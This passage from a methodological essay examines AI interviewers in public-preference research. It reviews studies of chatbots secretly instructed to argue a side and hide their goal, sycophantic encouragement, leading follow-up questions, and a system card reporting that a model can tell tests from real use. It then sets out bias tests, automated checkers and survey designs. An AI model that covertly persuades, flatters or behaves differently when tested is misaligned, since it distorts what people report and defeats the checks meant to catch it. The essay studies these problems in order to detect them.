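One reason for the difference is that people rarely talked about anything relevant. The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never came across it, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. But the estimated effect on those who did get an argument was only 0.068. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words mentioning basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing probably matters too, because the researchers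 measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas many people had last come across a hidden argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations gave the assistant an opening to raise basic income within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of getting an argument was 0.14.

An interview is more like the open conversation than like everyday use. The city chooses the subject, and every participant discusses it, possibly for twenty minutes. The obstacles that protected people from the hidden arguments don't apply. If support for the driving charge has a standard deviation of 2.5 points on the 0–10 scale, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations would be 0.9 points, and one of 0.034 would be less than 0.1 points.

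A side test in the same study is probably a better guide than either number. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. It presented a more positive view of social media to some of them and gave the others a balanced account of the pros and cons. The first group's attitudes ended up 0.168 standard deviations more positive, and the difference was still 0.101 three weeks later. Since both groups discussed the same subject, the difference measures the effect of a slant in the conversation, which is the risk for the city if its interviewer favours one side. On the 0–10 scale, 0.168 standard deviations would be about 0.4 points.

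Even that assistant had instructions to take a side. A neutral interviewer has no such instructions and should say much less than the person it is interviewing, so its effect is probably smaller. But none of these experiments sets a firm upper limit on that effect, because a long interview might bring up more considerations than a short argument does. Experiments with neutral interviewers provide more direct evidence.

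An interviewer can also influence people by helping them word their answers. Teng and colleagues cite research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' attitudes on societal issues, even when the users had been warned about the bias. An interviewer does something similar if it offers to finish a resident's sentence or asks her to approve its summary of her views. She may accept a phrase because it sounds better than her own, then start to think of the charge in those terms. It is safer for the interviewer to ask her to summarise her own view, or to write the summary after the interview and not show it to her.

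### Whether a warning is enough

Warnings do seem to help against chatbots that argue a case. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the disclosure that halved the effect was a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short, more general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Telling people that AI models can have instructions to persuade, and may present information selectively, also cut persuasion by nearly half. Adding which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference.

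If the city wants its AI system to win residents over, it should tell them, but then it isn't running a preference study. A warning is a poor substitute for testing an interviewer that is meant to be neutral. If these results carry over, a warning would leave about half of the effect in place. It could also cause reactivity. The people who saw the chatbot's instructions argued back more and felt colder towards it, and residents who treat an interviewer that way may give guarded answers or exaggerate their disagreement. It's better to find and fix any lean in the model before anyone takes part.

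### The matched-respondent test

The city can check its interviewer for bias by running it on pairs of simulated respondents played by another AI model. Both respondents in a pair might be 44-year-old nurses who live in the same suburb, drive to work and answer in short sentences, but one supports the driving charge and the other opposes it. If the interviewer consistently treats supporters and opponents differently, the difference can't be due to their jobs or how much they talk. Conlon and Schwardmann used a simple version of this method when they sent 102 models two standard opening messages for each of thirty decisions, one leaning each way.

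Tests should give the interviewer the same instructions and settings as in the real study. The interviews should be as long as real ones, because sycophancy can build up over several rounds. Some respondents should ask the interviewer what it thinks, get a fact wrong or object to its questions, since models that resist one kind of pressure may give in to another.

Coders then read the interviewer's replies and mark the encouraging ones. "That's such an important point" is encouraging, while "Thank you. Is there anything else?" is not. The coders shouldn't know which side the respondent was on. The city can hide the respondents' words and shuffle the transcripts, but some replies will still reveal the side, so it should ask coders to guess and check how often they are right. An AI model could do most of the coding if people check a sample. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their model's ratings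 correlated strongly with those of human assistants. The check is still necessary, though. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) compared chatbots' replies to relationship questions with their replies to the same questions from a flipped perspective, and found that human scores sometimes differed much more between the two versions than automated scores did.

Suppose the city runs 200 interviews with supporters and 200 with opponents. Coders find at least one encouraging reply in 46% of the supporters' transcripts and 31% of the opponents'. The gap is 15 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

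1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54/200 + 0.31 × 0.69/200) = 0.094

or about 9 points. The interval therefore runs from about 6 to 24 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the city can't tell whether the lean is slight or large. This calculation counts each transcript once, not each reply, because replies in the same interview tend to be similar.

The gap shows whether the interviewer favours one side, but it can't detect an interviewer that flatters everyone equally. For that, the city also needs respondents who haven't expressed a view. These are some patterns it might find:

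| Supporters encouraged | Opponents encouraged | Undecided encouraged | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 31% | 31% | The interviewer favours the charge |
| 70% | 70% | 31% | The interviewer flatters people who express a view |
| 31% | 31% | 31% | Neither fault shows up in its encouragement |

Even in the last row, the interviewer could steer people through its questions. Without praising anyone, it might ask supporters why they like the charge and ask opponents whether they have thought about air pollution. Coders should therefore also record which arguments the interviewer introduces, which side each one helps, and how often it asks people to defend their view.

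With 200 transcripts on each side, even a measured gap of zero would have a margin of error of about 9 points, so it wouldn't rule out a modest lean. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 700 transcripts on each side. The extra interviews are cheap, but coding them may be expensive. The city should decide before the test how large a gap it will accept, or it will be tempted to accept whatever gap it finds.

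If the interviewer fails, the city could tell it to acknowledge every answer with the same few neutral phrases, then test it again. The second test needs new respondents, since instructions that work on the first set may not work on others. The city should also repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model, even if the city's instructions haven't changed.

### What simulated respondents can't show

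A simulated respondent has no preferences that the interviewer could change. If it says at the end that it now opposes the charge, that shows how one model continues a conversation, not how a resident would react. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a similar problem with a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

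Simulated respondents may also be too easy to interview. A model playing an angry driver is likely to answer the question in full sentences and hold one consistent view, while a real driver might ramble, joke, contradict himself or bring up his divorce. The interviewer may be most sycophantic at those moments. The city could make the test more realistic by replaying messages from real pilot interviews, with participants' permission. Velez and colleagues did something similar when they tested their hidden instructions on conversations that participants had already had.

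The interviewer might also behave differently because it is being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have been modest so far. Using real messages should make the test harder to recognise, and the city can keep running the same checks on transcripts once the study begins. The city won't have matched pairs then, because real supporters and opponents differ in many other ways, but a sudden rise in encouraging replies would still be a reason to pause and investigate.

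Finally, coders judge what the interviewer wrote, but residents may read it differently. One commuter could take "I see" as agreement and another as doubt. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment would have failed a test for one-sided arguments, yet it brought the views of people with opposite leanings closer together. An interviewer could also pass that test and still change what people want by getting them to think about the charge for twenty minutes.

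## Conducting an interview with an AI interviewer

Researchers have begun to test how a fair interview affects real people by interviewing randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with those of people who only filled in a questionnaire.

### An interviewer told not to lead

*An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,243 Americans. Most of the team work at Ohio State University or the University of Houston, and one works for CloudResearch, the company whose interviewing software they used. Participants used seven-point scales to answer whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the country legally if they meet certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States.

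The researchers randomly divided people into five groups. The first answered only the two scale questions. The second also had to type a reply to "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" after each one. The third had a short AI interview after each answer, the fourth had the interview before each answer, and the fifth had only the interviews. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about personality and politics, which ended with the same two scale questions. The researchers instructed the interviewer to ask for people's reasons, one question at a time, with at most three follow-ups and no leading questions.

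People who had the interview first were 0.35 points more supportive of letting immigrants stay (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). There was no such effect on tariffs. The immigration shift is about 0.18 standard deviations, roughly what Velez and colleagues got from conversations that deliberately presented social media favorably. So instructing an AI interviewer not to lead people doesn't guarantee a small effect.

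But the interview may not have caused the whole shift. Before the scale question, only the interview-first group saw a line asking them to summarize their thoughts now that they had "thought it through". The proposal was also vague, and nearly half of the supporters who were interviewed after answering mentioned a clean criminal record. Some people in the interview-first group may have thought of requirements they could accept and then agreed with their own version of the policy. This is a guess, but it would explain why there was no effect for tariffs, which came with no such conditions.

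When the interview came second, the researchers compared each person's first answer with their answer at the end of the survey. The table shows how much more these answers changed than those of the group that only answered the scale questions, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Extremity" is the distance from the middle of the scale and ranges from 0 to 3.

| | Fixed "why" question | AI interview |
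|---|---|---|
| Share who changed their immigration answer | +6 points (2 to 11) | +13 points (9 to 18) |
| Share who changed their tariff answer | +3 points (−1 to 7) | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Extremity of immigration answers | +0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | +0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Extremity of tariff answers | +0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | +0.045 (0.020 to 0.090) |

An increase of 0.064 is equivalent to about 6 people in 100 moving one step away from the middle while nobody else moves. The effect is small, and the researchers had predicted the opposite when they registered the study. They had expected people who explained themselves to give more consistent answers, and an interviewer who asked about other arguments to make people less extreme.

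The fixed "why" question also seems to have made people's answers more extreme, by almost as much as the interview did on immigration and about half as much on tariffs, although the intervals for both estimates include zero. Explaining an opinion, even in an empty text box, may make people surer of it. The interview led more people to change their answers than the fixed question did, perhaps because they explained their views more fully. On immigration, people wrote 70 more words and gave 0.75 more reasons in the interview than in response to the fixed question. They gave their final answers only minutes later, so the experiment can't show whether any of these changes lasted.

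Austin and colleagues also looked for groups who were especially easy to influence. They made 588 comparisons and found 22 statistically significant differences, fewer than the 29 or so expected by chance. A city therefore couldn't avoid the problem by leaving out a few groups.

According to another AI model that checked the transcripts, the interviewer broke a rule in its instructions in about half of the interviews, and in more than 95% of those it asked two questions at once. This isn't surprising, because the instructions also told it to find out about people's emotions, the strength of their opinions and their openness to counter-arguments, all within three questions. Asking people whether they are open to counter-arguments may also lead them to think of some, or to hold their opinions more firmly.

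The AI interviewer was also told to find out which way people leaned if they gave a neutral answer. Among those who were neutral on tariffs, people who got the fixed "why" question more often wrote that they didn't know enough to judge, while people who talked to the AI took more concrete positions. The interviewer may have helped them express a view they already had, or it may have turned an honest "I don't know" into an opinion, which would be a serious fault in a study of what people want.

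### Agreeing with the chatbot's interpretation

An interviewer can also distort the results by telling people what they meant. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment at the research organisation NORC with 1,800 Americans. Participants answered questions about the country's most important problem, the economy, their preferred news source and their job. For one group, a chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. If someone wrote that groceries were too expensive, for example, it might ask whether the answer was about the cost of living.

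People accepted between 92% and 96% of the categories the chatbot proposed, depending on the question. Human coders who later sorted a sample of the answers agreed with only 61% to 91% of the chatbot's categories. The gap was large for the reasons people gave for their view of the economy, where respondents accepted 96% of the categories and coders agreed with 67%.

Some of this gap may be harmless, because people know what they meant and coders have to guess. But the coders put 10% to 40% of answers under "none of the above", while respondents chose it less than 5% of the time. Barari and colleagues attribute this to acquiescence, people's tendency to say yes whatever the question. A respondent may not care enough to correct a category that is nearly right, or may not want to prolong the conversation.

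Suppose 1,000 residents explain their view of the driving charge, and 200 give reasons that don't fit any of the city's categories. If only 50 of those 200 object when the interviewer proposes a category, the city will record the wrong reasons for the other 150. It could then truthfully report that residents had confirmed its interpretation of their answers.

Barari and colleagues suggest offering several possible categories, or showing the full list with the chatbot's choice already selected. The second idea seems risky because people often keep the default. It would be better to have a random half of residents choose from the full list without seeing the chatbot's suggestion, and compare the two halves. If the categories are only for the final report, the interviewer doesn't need to show them, and coders can sort the answers later.

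In a third group in the experiment, a chatbot asked people to expand on or clarify their answers. It did this for at least 96% of answers to each question, including many that were already clear. The follow-ups made people's opinions more specific and better explained, but lengthened the average interview from three minutes to six. The first follow-up also raised the dropout rate by 2 to 3 percentage points. The extra text used much the same words as other people's answers, so a city that wants a list of common reasons may not need to ask everyone for more detail.

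### What participants think of AI interviewers

People who finish an AI interview usually like it. In Anthropic's (2025) first test of its interviewing tool, with 1,250 professionals, 97.6% rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), people in Germany talked to an AI about migration, by typing or speaking, and then filled in a standard survey on the same subject. On average, participants rated the interviewer as polite, clear and impartial. They also found the interview more motivating than the survey and better at capturing their views.

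These ratings come from 571 of the 1,039 people who started the study. The researchers lost about a quarter because they couldn't match the interviews to the surveys, and others quit partway through, especially if they had to speak. Many who finished said they would prefer the standard survey next time. People who typed their answers were particularly likely to say this. Their replies also got shorter after about ten turns.

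A rating for impartiality is also weak evidence that an interviewer is neutral, because people tend to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased. Ratings are still useful for learning whether an interview is tiring or unpleasant. The study can't show whether the interview changed people's views on migration, because every participant did the interview before the survey.

Wuttke and colleagues also found that instructions written for one model may not work with the next. Shortly before the study began, OpenAI released GPT-5, and the team tried it with the instructions they had developed for GPT-4o. Although GPT-5 was more capable, it asked too many follow-up questions and let the conversation drift, so they went back to GPT-4o.

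### From emails to family

The largest study of this kind took place in December 2025, when Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to its interviewer about their hopes and fears for AI. In one week, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes the results.

Anthropic explains that researchers set the goals of such a study, Claude drafts the questions, and the researchers edit them before Claude conducts the interviews. In the earlier test with professionals, the tool's instructions also included the company's hypotheses about each group. The interviewer needs information about the subject but not the hypotheses, and including them seems unwise because an interviewer told what the company expects to find may follow up on the answers that fit.

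The interviewer first asked what people would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, and then whether AI had already taken a step towards that vision. It later asked whether AI could develop in ways that would be "contrary to your vision or what you value". By then, people had spent several minutes describing something they wanted, and they were being asked to think of threats to it. Anthropic classified 67% of participants as positive about AI overall, but people might have sounded less hopeful if they had started with their worries.

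Only people with a Claude account could take part, so the study missed people who had never tried AI. The interviewer was also a version of the product that participants used, and some may have been polite to it. Participants' accounts of their own habits need checking too. In the test with professionals, 65% said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and the rest said that it mainly did tasks for them. In the company's data on Claude conversations, the split was about even. This difference doesn't prove that anyone misreported their habits, because the samples were different and people may revise Claude's work after the conversation ends.

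Many people in the study first said they wanted to be more productive, and the interviewer followed up by asking what that would make possible for them. Some then talked about their families. Anthropic wrote that automating emails "became, in actuality, a desire to spend more time with family". The words "in actuality" imply that the second answer was the real one and that the follow-up had uncovered it.

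Some evidence supports this view. Few people want to answer emails faster for its own sake. One office worker in Colombia recalled that AI had let her cook with her mother the previous Tuesday, which happened before the interviewer asked her anything. The follow-up also didn't push everyone in the same direction. The largest group, about 19%, still mainly wanted to do better work, while about 11% mainly wanted more time for family, friends and leisure.

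On the other hand, asking what productivity would make possible assumes that people want it for the sake of something else. The question makes "more emails" an odd reply and favors answers people would be happy to give, such as "my children." The cooking story shows that the worker enjoyed the evening, but it doesn't show that time with her mother was what she most wanted from AI before the interviewer asked.

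Most of these people probably cared about their families long before the interview, but the idea that this was what they wanted from AI may have been new. The interviewer had asked two different questions, so the second answer doesn't correct the first. A company deciding which tool to build should pay attention to the request for help with emails. If it is deciding whether the tool should encourage people to keep working in the evening, the answer about family matters more.

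An experiment could help show how much the follow-up question led people to mention family. The interviewer could ask one random group what being more productive would make possible, and ask another to say more about what they wanted. If both groups mentioned family about equally often, the wording of the follow-up probably wasn't the reason.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the order of the questions and the choice of participants may have made people dwell on the positive and on conflicts between their hopes and fears. But they argue that the interview can't explain all of their results. For example, people who valued AI for emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it, while hopes and fears about the economy were much less closely linked. The researchers say that if the interview had created these links, the links should have been about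 equally strong.

This is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the interview. The question about threats to a person's vision may lead more naturally to a fear of dependence than to a fear of unemployment. The argument is also about how hopes and fears go together, so it doesn't answer the objection to the follow-up about underlying hopes.

Qualitative researchers are supposed to consider how their own background affects what people tell them in interviews, and to discuss this openly. In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue that an AI can't do this because it has no life history and can't reflect on itself. They argue that it still isn't neutral, since it may have learned the dominant views of its time. They also point out that Anthropic didn't say what instructions it had given the system for its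 follow-up questions.

The last point seems the most important for judging the answers about family, because readers need to know whether the company told the interviewer to look for deeper hopes. The point about reflection is less decisive, because the people who write the instructions can examine their own assumptions and have an exact record of every question. They could also ask another thousand people the same follow-up question, which nobody can do with a human interviewer's hunch.

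One participant has published what appears to be a full transcript in the blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The participant said they wanted help with research and planning. When the interviewer asked what this would "free you up to actually do", they replied that they wanted to be like the conductor of a symphony. The interviewer called this "a powerful image" and kept coming back to it. Later, the participant described a conversation with a chatbot that had left them in a bad mental state for a few days. The interviewer spoke of "losing your sense of self", which the participant hadn't said.

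This is only one interview, and the participant didn't object. Three months later, they wrote that they still wanted to be the conductor. But someone who later searched the transcript for loss of identity would find it in the interviewer's words.

### Follow-up questions that don't suggest an answer

Suppose a resident gives the driving charge 4 out of 10 and says it would make her life harder. The interviewer could say that many people feel that way and ask if she is mainly worried about the cost. She may well agree, since the cost does bother her a little. If it asks "In what way would it make your life harder?" instead, she might explain that she drives her mother to hospital appointments because her mother can't manage the bus. The first question would lead the city to consider a discount, and the second an exemption for hospital trips.

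The safest follow-ups repeat the person's own words and add as little as possible.

| The resident's remark | A follow-up that adds something | A safer follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| It's unfair. | Unfair to people on low incomes? | What seems unfair about it? |
| It depends on the buses. | So you'd support it if there were night buses? | How does it depend on the buses? |
| I'd probably drive less. | Great, so it would help clean up the air? | Can you say more about that? |
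| I don't really know. | Which way would you lean if you had to choose? | That's fine. Let's go on to the next question. |

The interview should begin with the scale question and let people answer "I haven't thought about this". But people who give a number may spend the rest of the interview defending it. In the experiment by Austin and colleagues, people who supported tariffs were more likely to talk about domestic production if they had answered the scale question first, and about protecting jobs if they had been interviewed first. The city could therefore ask a small random group an open question first, and use that group only to learn about people's reasons.

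The interviewer shouldn't praise answers, but it may need to encourage people so they don't give up. Barari and colleagues mention research in which motivating messages made people more engaged. The city can write these messages beforehand, such as "You're halfway through, and your answers are useful." It can show them to everyone at the same points, so that nobody gets more encouragement for one opinion than for another.

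The interviewer shouldn't offer summaries or examples of possible reasons. If an answer is unclear, it can quote the unclear phrase and ask what the person meant. But if a resident asks what the charge would involve, refusing to answer would be unhelpful and might leave her judging a different policy from the one proposed. The city should prepare a short factual answer about the hours, the price and the vehicles affected, and the interviewer should give it word for word.

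Two or three follow-ups on a subject are probably enough, and none are needed if the first answer is clear. The software should enforce this limit. Austin and colleagues put their limit only in the interviewer's instructions, and the interviewer sometimes exceeded it. The NORC team's software allowed no more than one follow-up per question. A limit works better if the interviewer has less to find out. Three questions are enough to learn someone's main reasons, but not enough to also learn about their emotions and openness to persuasion.

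Neutral follow-ups can miss things that matter to people, because people don't always think of them unprompted. A driver might care a lot about night buses but not mention them unless somebody else does. The interviewer should therefore ask about night buses, air pollution or opposing arguments at the end, in fixed wording. The city can learn from the answers, but it shouldn't count them as reasons that residents raised themselves.

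### Checking transcripts for leading questions

Nobody can read 80,000 interviews closely, so researchers need some way to find out whether the interviewer followed these rules. This is especially important when a system chooses its questions for the results they are likely to produce. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, built an interviewer that does this. It imagines several ways the conversation could continue, gives each one a score, and uses the best to plan its next questions. The score is

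U = αC − βL + γE

where C is how thoroughly the interview covers the planned subjects, L is its length, and E is how many relevant new themes come up. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each.

This formula does not penalise influence, so the score goes up if a leading question gets someone to talk at length about a new theme. In a trial with a simulated lawyer, the interviewer suggested thinking of AI as "a kind of 'stress test' for your own reasoning" and asked how he designed his use of it to produce insights. The simulated lawyer replied that he treated AI as a "deliberate stress test". The interviewer had assumed that he had such a strategy and had given him a name for it, though a real lawyer might have objected.

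Anugraha and colleagues say that researchers can add other considerations to the formula. For example, they could subtract an amount each time the interviewer mentions an idea before the participant does. This would make the system less likely to choose questions that introduce new ideas.

They also tested SparkMe on real people, randomly assigning 70 professionals to be interviewed by it or by an older system called MimiTalk. Both systems asked very few leading or suggestive questions. Experts who read ten transcripts from each rated SparkMe's follow-up questions higher, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 2.70. They rated MimiTalk higher for leaving participants in control of their own account, at 4.20 compared with 3.75. The second difference could easily be chance with so few transcripts, but it is a reason to test whether better probing leaves participants with less control.

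A city could automate such a check by having a second AI model read each question along with the conversation before it. The model would flag questions that assume a fact nobody has mentioned, suggest an answer or express approval, and people would review the flagged questions. Suppose the interviewer asks 10,000 questions, 200 of them leading, and the model flags 80% of the leading ones and 3% of the rest. People would review 454 questions, 160 of them leading, and the other 40 leading questions would be missed.

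| | Questions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Not leading | 9,800 | 294 | 9,506 |

Only 160 of the 454 flagged questions, about 35%, are really leading, and another 40 leading questions go unflagged. Austin and colleagues also had a problem with false alarms. Their checker flagged the interviewer for pushing back against people's opinions in about 5% of interviews, but in many of these cases the interviewer was asking for examples or trying to clarify an answer.

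In practice, the city wouldn't know that the checker catches 80% of leading questions, but it could estimate the rate by adding obviously leading questions to copies of the transcripts and counting how many the checker flags. Subtle ones are harder to catch, so people should also read a random sample of the questions it didn't flag. It may help to use a checker from a different developer, because one that shares the interviewer's assumptions might not flag its loaded questions.

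An interviewer can steer people by choosing what to follow up, which even a perfect check of individual questions would miss. If a resident mentions cost, buses and her mother's appointments, and the interviewer always asks about cost, cost will look like her main concern in the transcript. The city should therefore also count how often each subject people raise gets a follow-up. If cost gets one 70% of the time and hospital trips only 20%, the interviewer favors cost, and the results will wrongly attribute that preference to residents.

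## Measuring how much the study moved its participants

Even if every transcript looks fair, the interviews may have changed what people want. To find out, the city has to compare the people it interviewed with similar people it didn't.

Suppose the city has a panel of 1,600 residents who have agreed to take part in research. It randomly picks 800 of them and interviews them about the driving charge in week 1, starting with the 0–10 scale question. In week 5, all 1,600 answer that question in a short survey. The average answers, which are invented, are:

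| | Week 1 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Not interviewed | not asked | 5.7 |

### Why before and after isn't enough

Support among the interviewed residents fell by 0.5 points, and it would be easy to blame the interview. But the other residents averaged 5.7 in week 5, and because the city chose the groups at random, they probably started near 6.0 too. Most of the fall would then have happened anyway. The estimated effect of the interview is the difference between the groups in week 5:

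5.5 − 5.7 = −0.2

*Analyzing the impact of events through surveys* (Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe, 2026) describes other problems with surveying the same people before and after an event, such as a political debate. People may react to the event before it happens, and they may misreport their views more in one survey than in the other. Answering the first survey can also affect answers to the second. People who want to seem consistent may repeat their first answer, so an unchanged average wouldn't prove that an interview had no effect.

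The comparison between groups works only if it includes everyone the city assigned. If only 560 of the 800 turn up for the interview, they may care more about transport than those who stay away. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley discuss a similar problem, in which only 30% of the pupils invited to remedial reading lessons attend. They recommend comparing everyone invited with everyone not invited. If the invitation itself has no effect, the city can attribute the whole −0.2 difference to the 70% who took part, so the average effect on them is −0.2/0.7, or about −0.29.

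### The question and the conversation

The −0.2 combines the effects of the scale question in week 1 and the conversation that followed. To separate them, the city could give a third random group only the scale question in week 1. If that group averages 5.8 in week 5, the subtractions are:

- Effect of the question: 5.8 − 5.7 = +0.1
- Effect of adding the conversation: 5.5 − 5.8 = −0.3

A study that compares two kinds of interview still needs a group that isn't interviewed. *Can AI interview?* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to an AI or a human interviewer, with the same instructions and chat window. This is a good way to find out how the two differ, but if both interviewers lowered support by 0.2 points, the difference between them would be zero and the comparison wouldn't reveal the change.

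The three groups also don't show what the conversation would do to people who hadn't given a number first. For this the city needs the Solomon four-group design, which the psychologist Richard Solomon published in 1949. It covers every combination of having or not having the first question (the pretest) and the conversation. In week 5 the averages might be:

| | Conversation | No conversation |
|---|---|---|
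| Scale question first | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| No scale question first | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The conversation lowers support by 0.3 points among people who gave a number first and has no effect on the others. The difference between these two effects is called the interaction:

(5.5 − 5.8) − (5.7 − 5.7) = −0.3

Campbell and Stanley give the example of an audience that watches *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against antisemitism, right after a 100-item test of their attitudes to Jews. Without the test, some people might just enjoy the love story. The test could alert them to the film's message, so the film might persuade only people who had taken the test. But the few experiments Campbell and Stanley knew of had found either no such effect or the opposite. In Solomon's own study, a pretest made spelling lessons less effective.

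Estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes four times as many people, because the interaction combines four averages instead of two and each group has to be twice as large. With 800 people in each group and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the interaction of −0.3 would have a margin of error of ±0.35. The four-group design makes sense if the city is deciding whether to open its interviews with a scale question, but two groups are enough to measure the effect of the interview as a whole.

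### Whether the effect lasts

The gap in week 5 may disappear by the time residents vote. To check, the city could split each group at random, survey one half in week 5, and leave the other half alone until week 26. This is better than surveying everyone twice, because by week 26 the comparison group would have answered a survey too. If interviewed residents and the rest both average 5.9 in week 26, the effect seems to have faded. If interviewed residents average 5.7 and the rest average 5.9, it has probably lasted.

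The city has to compare the two gaps directly. A gap that is statistically significant in week 5 but not in week 26 may not have shrunk, because chance can put a result on either side of the significance threshold. Campbell and Stanley complained of a similar mistake in education research, where researchers found a significant gain in one group but not the other and concluded that the groups differed.

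Earlier research gives little guidance on how long to wait. Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*, mention one study in which questions about drunk driving and petty theft affected later answers after a month but not after a year. In another, questions about drug and alcohol use still had an effect a year later.

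A longer wait also means more people drop out. Okubo (2026), in *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples*, calculates how much this can bias a comparison between a panel and newly recruited people. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve and 20% of the panel has left for unknown reasons. If the strongest opponents of the charge left, the remaining members would average about 0.35 standard deviations above the newcomers even if the study had no effect. If the strongest supporters left, they would average 0.35 below. Without further assumptions, the possible effects on those who stayed therefore span 0.70 standard deviations, or 1.75 points on the city's scale, which is far more than the effect the city is looking for. These are worst cases, but they are a good reason to spend money on reminders.

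### How many people the city needs

The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two averages is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which is known as 80% power. The formula simplifies to about 15.7/d².

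| Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations (0.25 points) | about 1,570 |
| 0.034 standard deviations (0.085 points) | about 13,600 |
| 0.034, with a pretest correlated 0.8 with the outcome | about 4,900 |

The second row is the effect that Velez and colleagues found for eight weeks of hidden arguments. Few cities could afford a study large enough to detect it. The third row needs fewer participants because each person's earlier answer helps predict their later one. A pretest that has a correlation of r with the later answer removes a share r² of the variation between people, so the city needs only 1 − r² times as many participants. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36% of 13,600, or about 4,900.

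But the pretest can also change people's answers. If both groups answer the scale question in week 1, any effect it has cancels out when the city subtracts one average from the other. The city therefore measures how the conversation affects people who have already given a number, and the study has no participants who were left alone for comparison.

A pretest can also make later effects look smaller. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six well-known survey experiments with 13,163 Americans and randomly varied whether people took a pretest. In three of the experiments, the pretest was the same question people answered after receiving new information or a message. Each of these ran in three samples, and in all nine comparisons the effect was smaller with a pretest, by a median of about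 25%. Only three of the nine differences were statistically significant on their own, but all nine would be unlikely to point the same way by chance.

Jordan and colleagues still recommend pretests for most experiments, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. The city's numbers support this. If a pretest reduced an effect of 0.034 by a quarter, the city would need about 8,700 people per group instead of 4,900, which is still fewer than the 13,600 it would need without a pretest. If the correlation were below about 0.66, however, the city would need more people with the pretest than without it.

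The city may be able to avoid the problem by using information it already has, such as car ownership or an old survey on another subject. Campbell and Stanley suggest using school grades this way. If this information correlates at 0.5 with support for the charge, it reduces the 13,600 to about 10,200.

### When there is no significant effect

In the two-group example, the margin of error for the effect of −0.2 is

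1.96 × 2.5 × √(2/800) = 0.245

The 95% interval runs from about −0.45 to +0.05. Since it includes zero, the city could truthfully report no statistically significant effect from the interview. But the interval also includes a fall of 0.4 points. With 800 people in each group, the study had only about a 50% chance of detecting a real shift of 0.25 points, so failing to detect one is weak evidence that there was none.

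An equivalence test is better suited to showing that an effect is small. Before collecting data, the city states the largest shift it could tolerate, for example 0.1 standard deviations or 0.25 points in either direction. It then tests separately whether the shift is above −0.25 and whether it is below +0.25. The interview passes if both tests are significant at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.25 and +0.25. Here the 90% interval runs from −0.41 to +0.01, so the interview fails. The city has shown neither that the interview changed people nor that any shift was smaller than 0.25 points.

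For a margin of m standard deviations and 80% power, the number of people per group is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / m²

A margin of 0.1 therefore requires about 1,700 people per group. This assumes the true effect is exactly zero. If the interview had a small effect within the margin, the city would need more people. In a very large study, an effect can be statistically significant and still small enough to tolerate.

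The right margin depends on how the results will be used. A shift of 0.25 points may not matter if the city wants to know roughly how popular the charge is, but it could matter a great deal before a close referendum.

The same reasoning applies to older research. In the review by Miles and colleagues, seven randomised trials measured people by interview. The average effect on health behaviour was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10. An average effect on behaviour much above 0.1 is therefore unlikely for interviews of that kind, though a smaller effect is still possible.

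### What an average can hide

Because opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, the city should also compare how spread out the answers are. If the interview moves half the residents up by two points and the other half down by two, regardless of where they started, the standard deviation rises from 2.5 to about 3.2. The average distance from the middle of the scale is worth comparing too.

Neither measure would detect residents swapping positions with each other. To detect that, the city needs first answers from both groups so it can check whether more people changed their minds after the interview than after the scale question alone. Austin and colleagues found this kind of change in their experiment.

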